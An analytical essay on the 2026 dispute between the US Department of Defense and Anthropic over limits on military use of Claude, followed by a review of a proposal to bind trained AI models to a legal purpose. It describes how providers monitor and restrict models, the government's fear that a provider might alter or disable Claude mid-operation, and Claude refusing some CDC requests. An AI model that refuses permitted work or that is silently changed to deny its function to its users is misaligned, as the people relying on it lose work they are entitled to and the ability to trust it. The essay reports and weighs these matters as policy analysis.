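On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put the term "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Techdirt quotes his memo as telling his department to use "models free from usage policy constraints". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department reportedly asked other AI companies to allow any lawful use too. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

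OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". A few days later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone and added that even OpenAI had called the deal's announcement confusing.

A technical filter could in principle restrict a model more firmly than a contract clause, but a supplier that has agreed to allow every lawful use would find it hard to justify blocking one.

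### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

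After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he issued formal designations under two procurement laws. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

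Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### How a company enforces a usage policy

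Michael's fear would have been reasonable if the department had used Claude as an ordinary customer does, on servers the provider controls. A provider can check who opens an account, monitor what the customer does, filter requests and answers with programs called classifiers, and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it shut down state-sponsored attempts to abuse Claude for cyberattacks.

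The department's version of Claude, Claude Gov, runs on systems that Anthropic does not control. The District Court for the Northern District of California describes the arrangement in detail, and the government did not dispute the description.

| Control | Anthropic's commercial service | The department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Anthropic can turn a customer away | Anthropic only delivers the model, and others decide who uses it |
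| Monitoring | Safeguards look for harmful activity in real time | Software scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic sees neither scores nor prompts |
| Blocking | Safeguards can sometimes intervene | The scoring software cannot intervene |
| Termination | Anthropic can cut off access | Anthropic cannot shut down a model it has delivered |

The court therefore called the policy for the department "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could sue over a breach or refuse to supply the next model, but only if it learned of the breach. That is unlikely in a classified programme, because an official who told the company about a forbidden use might be committing a crime.

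An episode in early 2026 shows how little Anthropic could see of Claude's military use. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Michael's memorandum still cited Anthropic's question to Palantir as a reason for distrust, although asking a contractor was one of the few ways Anthropic had of finding out how the military used its model.

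Training is the only control that stays with the model wherever it runs. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a kind of request, Claude still refuses it on a classified network, though with the error rates found in tests of narrower restrictions. Anthropic cannot alter a model it has delivered. To change what the model refuses, it would have to train a new one, which the department would test before approving.

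### The company's argument

Anthropic's argument about weapons rests on Claude's reliability. The company has trained and tested Claude and knows some of the ways it fails, and a mistake in choosing a target could kill people. A company that makes step stools can similarly forbid loads above 150 kilograms without dictating what customers use the stools for. Anthropic's reason may not last if AI becomes more reliable. Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the department on making AI reliable enough for them.

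On surveillance, by contrast, Anthropic mainly fears that Claude would do the job well, assembling scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. It also raised a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The main objection gets stronger as models improve. Product safety law offers it little support, because makers rarely forbid a use because their product is too good at it. The objection rests on a supplier's freedom to decide what it will sell, and Anthropic acted consistently with that by repeatedly offering to help the department move to another supplier.

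### The department's argument

The department's best argument is that elected officials should decide the limits on military use of AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If each supplier added its own bans, American surveillance policy would depend partly on which company had won a contract. People who like Anthropic's two bans might object if another supplier banned using its model to help arm an ally.

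A commander who relies on a model needs to know before an operation that she may use it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, stresses this uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), where he objects to a supplier of critical AI "that reserves control over lawful military uses". Amodei answers that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use, and that no private company should take part in operational decisions. That answer works for clear cases, but a dispute over whether a particular drone system counts as fully autonomous would be hard to keep out of operational decisions.

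Claude had already refused some government requests in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected the company of bad faith.

These arguments give the department good reason to buy from someone else. They also give it some reason to keep Claude out of contractors' work on military systems, where the same limits would apply indirectly. They don't explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for payroll.

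### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations rested on different laws. The District Court for the Northern District of California heard the challenges to Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation made under section 3252. It suspended all three measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. By August the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and argued instead that the company might hide changes in a future version. The court found no evidence that Anthropic planned to do so. It held that the government had punished the company for public criticism, violating its First Amendment right to free speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The court also said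 the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

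The 2018 law has a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny explains that the majority read it to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" required deception, and that the law was never meant to reach a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label.

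The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California court attributed the government's actions to Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit attributed them to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The timing fits both explanations. Hegseth tied his threat of 24 February to the contract term, but he made it only after weeks of press coverage and carried it out the day after Amodei's public refusal. The breadth of the February orders supports the California court's explanation, since a disagreement about military contracts doesn't explain a ban at the housing finance agency. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, for which the refused term is a more plausible cause.

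If the majority's reading stands, it could discourage suppliers from enforcing a purpose through design. A company that trains its model to refuse certain lawful military tasks has designed the product to deny a function, which the majority says the law covers. EU legislators took the opposite approach to sexual images in July by making adequate safeguards a condition of selling an image generator that could easily produce them.

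On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now, the designation under section 3252 and the wider boycott have no effect, but the exclusion under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

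### The military exclusion in the AI Act

The AI Act would not settle a dispute like this in Europe. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A European defence ministry could therefore use a model to choose targets without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements, though it would still have to follow the laws of war and national law.

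The exclusion depends on purpose. If an army lends its image analysis system to the police to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells a chatbot to both the public and a defence ministry must still follow the Act for the public version. But when a government says a system serves only national security, it is describing its own purpose, and secrecy makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. A supplier's usage policy may then be one of the few rules written specifically for the AI system, though the supplier has little means of enforcing it.

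## The proposal to bind trained models to a purpose

Anthropic's two bans applied to the Department of Defense only through a contract. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose that the law attach a purpose to the model itself, so that the purpose would bind everyone who later obtains the model. They extend purpose limitation, the data protection rule against reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose it was collected for, to trained models and anonymised training data. They circulated the article in January 2024, before the AI Act was final, and published it in a law journal in 2025.

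### A depression detector in a job interview

Suppose researchers at a university hospital want to detect depression from speech. Psychiatric patients volunteer recordings and medical records because they want diagnosis to improve. The researchers anonymise the data and train the model so that nobody can recover a patient's details from it. The hospital then sells a copy of the model to a company whose software evaluates video job interviews. The software ranks one applicant lower because her voice resembles those of depressed patients.

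Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier use this example to show how a useful medical project can end in discrimination. heise online's *AI models*, an interview with the two scholars, mentions a company that already offers employers similar software, meant to recognise depressed applicants by their voice. The prediction may be only one part of an overall score, so the employer need never see the word "depression". The hospital could also share the anonymised recordings and let the buyer train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite a 2023 press report that UK Biobank, a store of volunteers' health data, had shared data with insurance companies.

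Under the GDPR, the hospital needs a legal basis for collecting the recordings, and the employer needs one for analysing the applicant's voice. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data between those steps, so the purpose the patients agreed to does not limit later uses of the model. The applicant cannot invoke that purpose, because none of the training data was about her. She does have rights over the prediction about her own health, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that companies can make consent a condition of considering an application. Such consent is legally weak because the GDPR requires people to give it freely. However, she would have to find out about the model before she could challenge the consent.

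The gap is somewhat narrower than the preprint suggests. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract a person's training data from the model, or obtain it by querying the model, is insignificant. The hospital would have to document its tests, and an authority might expect more tests for a public model than for one that only staff can use.

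But the GDPR does not apply to a model that passes the anonymity test. The EDPB adds that if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then anonymizes it, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation. The GDPR would therefore not stop the hospital from selling a model trained on its patients' data, as long as the model is anonymous.

Anonymity can also depend on who holds the data, according to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Recordings that are personal data at the hospital, where staff can match them to names, might be anonymous at a software company that has no way to match them. The definition of personal data may change, because the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that negotiations over amendments to the GDPR have also touched on the concept.

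Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the interview company, as the buyer, would have a provider's duties because its software evaluates job applicants. In the version of the Act that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier analysed, these duties included disclosing why the training data was originally collected, but the new purpose did not have to be compatible with the original one. The Act also bans emotion recognition in the workplace, which might stop this product, though the company could argue that depression is an illness and not an emotion.

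### What the rule would require

The proposal has one rule for models and another for datasets. Developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected the training data. Anyone who trains a model on an existing dataset would have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data is now anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier combine these rules with a series of duties:

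1. Before training, the developer states the model's purpose and checks it against the purpose of the data.
2. The developer assesses what else people could do with the model, including uses it does not intend.
3. If any of those uses is high-risk, the developer registers the model in a public database. Models that could affect very many people, for example through office software, also belong there.
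4. Anyone who later uses, modifies or republishes the model must keep to its stated purpose.
5. A public authority, possibly the Commission's AI Office, checks that later uses are compatible with the registered purpose.

The hospital would state a purpose such as "diagnosing and treating psychiatric illness". Its assessment would identify recruitment as a possible high-risk use, so the hospital would have to register the model. It could not lawfully sell the model to the interview company. If the company got a copy anyway, an authority would only need to show that a registered medical model was running inside a recruitment product, not that the software had discriminated against anyone.

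Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's argument has changed somewhat over time. In *Regulating AI via Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), they argued mainly from the need to prevent risk. They wrote that powerful organisations could use trained models in ways that damage society, and that the public should therefore have democratic control over where such models may be used. In the abstract of their 2025 article, reprinted by The Living Library, they put more weight on the failure of existing law. They write that purpose limitation is often impossible to enforce against powerful AI models, and they name anonymised datasets as a danger alongside the models.

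The rule for datasets also became less strict. In the preprint, a model's training and use had to follow the purposes for which the data was collected. On the project's web page, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier require only that the purposes be compatible. The preprint had left open whether compatibility would be enough, but warned that the GDPR's criteria for it are much too vague. Without better criteria, the new rule would be too vague as well, and a company could argue that assessing mental health in interviews is compatible with assessing it in a clinic.

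### Why bind the model as well as its use

One reason for the proposal is to keep patients' trust, because those who suspect that their recordings will help employers reject people may stop volunteering. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026), a study of online posts, found people questioning whether anyone should reuse clinical data to train AI. One wrote, "Basically they want your data to train their new robo doc." People who post about such things are probably more worried than most patients. The quoted complaint was about medical AI, so limiting the model to "medical care" would not have satisfied its author.

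Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's more original argument concerns people outside the dataset. Data from a few hundred volunteers can allow a company to predict depression in anyone whose voice it can record. Each volunteer is therefore also deciding for everybody else, and Ruschemeier told heise online that individual consent is the wrong instrument for such a decision. The two scholars conclude that the law should control who possesses the model, because possessing it gives a company power over people it has not yet assessed.

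Most laws apply only once someone uses a thing harmfully, and Ruschemeier accepts that a restriction on freedom needs a justification. In the same interview she said there was no constitutional basis for regulating anonymised data, because one cannot generally derive harm from it, though she thinks models are easier to regulate. Her point about anonymised data weakens the rule for datasets, although the rule applies only once someone starts training a model. The case for early control is stronger for the depression detector, because its harmful second use is easy to foresee.

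Early control can also block useful applications. A crisis helpline might want to use the detector to help prioritize callers, but the strict rule would forbid this if the patients had agreed only to hospital diagnosis. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that the rule would encourage research overall by giving volunteers a reason to trust it. This is plausible but untested. The small number of people who left TraceTogether is weak evidence of how patients would respond, because patients, unlike many of that app's users, can simply decline to take part.

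### Could "general assistance" be a purpose?

Data protection law already requires a purpose when developers train a model on personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB tells authorities to expect some detail, such as the type of model, its expected functions, and whether the developer means to sell it or use it internally. The EDPB says some of the context should be clear even when the developer does not yet know the model's final use. A developer might meet this expectation with "a conversational assistant for commercial sale". The Opinion does not analyse when a new purpose is compatible with an old one, the question that matters most for the depression detector.

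Later guidance adds little. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers who have not decided a general-purpose model's precise use state their objective in developing it, in particular whether that objective is commercial, public or scientific. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Caught in the web* that the earlier Opinion had not covered this. But the recommendation concerns the developer's "legitimate interest", a legal ground for processing data, which the EDPB distinguishes from the purpose of the processing. On purpose limitation itself, the draft mostly refers back to the Opinion.

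Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, are stricter and doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose, because people must be able to foresee how an organisation will process their data. They also treat training, validation and application as separate stages, each of which may change the purpose. "General assistance" would probably fail their test, because someone who posts about a divorce on a forum cannot foresee from that phrase that a model will learn from the post and later help an employer write dismissal letters.

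Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not directly say whether "general assistance" would count as a purpose, and they leave the question of how to document purposes to later research. Their example, "medical care", is also broad, but it excludes recruitment and insurance, while "general assistance" excludes almost nothing. If authorities accepted "general assistance", the rule would hardly affect chatbots. If they rejected it, a provider might instead choose "office work", which includes ranking job applicants.

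The training data causes a further problem. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains that developers once needed labelled data for each task, so they trained seizure models on seizure recordings. A foundation model can train on data collected for many different purposes, and nobody has to define its task during training. Chatbot developers go further by collecting text from much of the public web.

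The rule's effect on a general-purpose model depends on whose purpose counts. If the writers' purpose counts, a strict rule would forbid nearly every such model, because hardly any of them wrote their text to train a chatbot. If the collecting company's purpose counts, a developer that scrapes the web to train a general model satisfies the rule automatically. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's definitions refer to the purpose of *collection*, which favours the second, more lenient reading. Under that reading, the rule would restrict a hospital with 300 volunteers more than a company that had copied millions of people's posts.

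### Keeping a list of purposes current

A legislature could avoid vague purposes by writing the list of purposes itself. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest examining this option and point to the European Health Data Space, an EU law on the reuse of health data. The law permits uses such as health research and education, and prohibits others, including decisions to exclude people from insurance. But Ruschemeier told heise online that the permitted purposes are very broad, and that it is unclear under the law how anyone would control the further use of anonymised data.

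The two scholars propose no procedure for keeping such a list up to date. A list of *permitted* purposes would quickly become outdated for a chatbot, because users invent harmless new tasks every day. A list of *prohibited* purposes would need fewer changes, since any use not on it would remain allowed, but it would miss new abuses until someone added them. It would also closely resemble AI companies' existing usage policies, except that legislators would choose the bans and authorities could enforce them against people who had not signed a contract.

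How easily officials can change the list also matters. If a government can change it by decree, as in France's camera trial, updates are quick but Parliament has no vote. A list that only legislators can change is less likely to expand gradually, but its mistakes may go uncorrected for years.

### Copies that anyone can download

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would allow developers to publish model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the stated purpose would bind everyone who downloads them. If the model has high-risk secondary uses, the developer would need the authority's permission to publish the weights. The authority could instead require "hosted access", in which people use the model through the developer's servers without receiving a copy.

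Hosted access would make the depression detector easier to control. The hospital could give access only to clinics, and might notice if a customer sent thousands of short recordings that sounded like job interviews. But clinics would have to send recordings of patients to an outside server, and some would refuse.

Once the weights are public, the proposal offers no technical way to trace them. A company can download a model, train it a little further and sell it under another name. The public register would help an inspector only if she could recognise the model inside the product. Ruschemeier argues that models are easier to regulate than data because they need infrastructure and cannot suddenly appear all over the world. This is true of training a large model, but anyone can copy one that is already public, and a small speech model needs little equipment to run.

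Engineers have tried to attach restrictions to data. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) describes a way of recoding images so that only one authorised model can interpret them. The method does not bind that model to a purpose, so if it is a general-purpose model, its owner can still use it to analyse the images for any reason.

### Regulating capabilities and sectors instead

The main alternative is to regulate powerful models by what they can do, and to regulate particular uses under the rules of their sector. The AI Act already does much of this, with duties for general-purpose models and a list of high-risk uses. Under this approach, employment law would determine whether an employer may infer an applicant's mental health, regardless of the model's origin.

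A ban on inferring mental illness in recruitment has the great advantage of applying wherever the model came from, since the applicant suffers the same wrong in each case. Suppose an interview company pays people to record their voices and tells them openly that it wants to detect depression in job applicants. The data and the model have the same purpose, so purpose limitation alone would allow the product. A general chatbot might also pick up signs of depression from a recording, though nobody trained it for that. The ban would cover these cases without anyone having to investigate where the training data came from.

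| Case | Purpose bound to the model | Rules by capability and sector |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital sells its detector to a recruitment company | Forbids the sale | Can restrict the screening, but not the sale |
| A company builds a detector for recruitment from the start | Allows it, unless the law prohibits that purpose | Can restrict the screening |
| A recruiter asks a general chatbot to judge an applicant's voice | Has little effect if "general assistance" is a valid purpose | Can restrict the screening |
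| A dating app uses the hospital's detector on its members | Forbids the use | May have no rule for this sector |

The alternative's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that legislators must anticipate each harmful use, and a model can be used in a sector they have not considered. Even where a rule exists, the applicant may never discover that software assessed her mental health. Rules based on capability do not fill this gap, because they focus on the largest models. A specialised speech model would probably need only a tiny fraction of the computing power at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier rightly object that computing power alone is a poor measure of a model's danger to society.

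Sector rules also do not protect the patients, because the hospital could still sell what it had learned from their illnesses. Legislators could therefore keep purpose limitation for models trained on data that people entrust to a hospital, school or public authority for a stated reason. In those cases the purpose is known before training, and a regulator can compare later uses with it. For a chatbot trained on text from the open web, sector rules offer more protection, because they do not require anyone to decide what the model is for.
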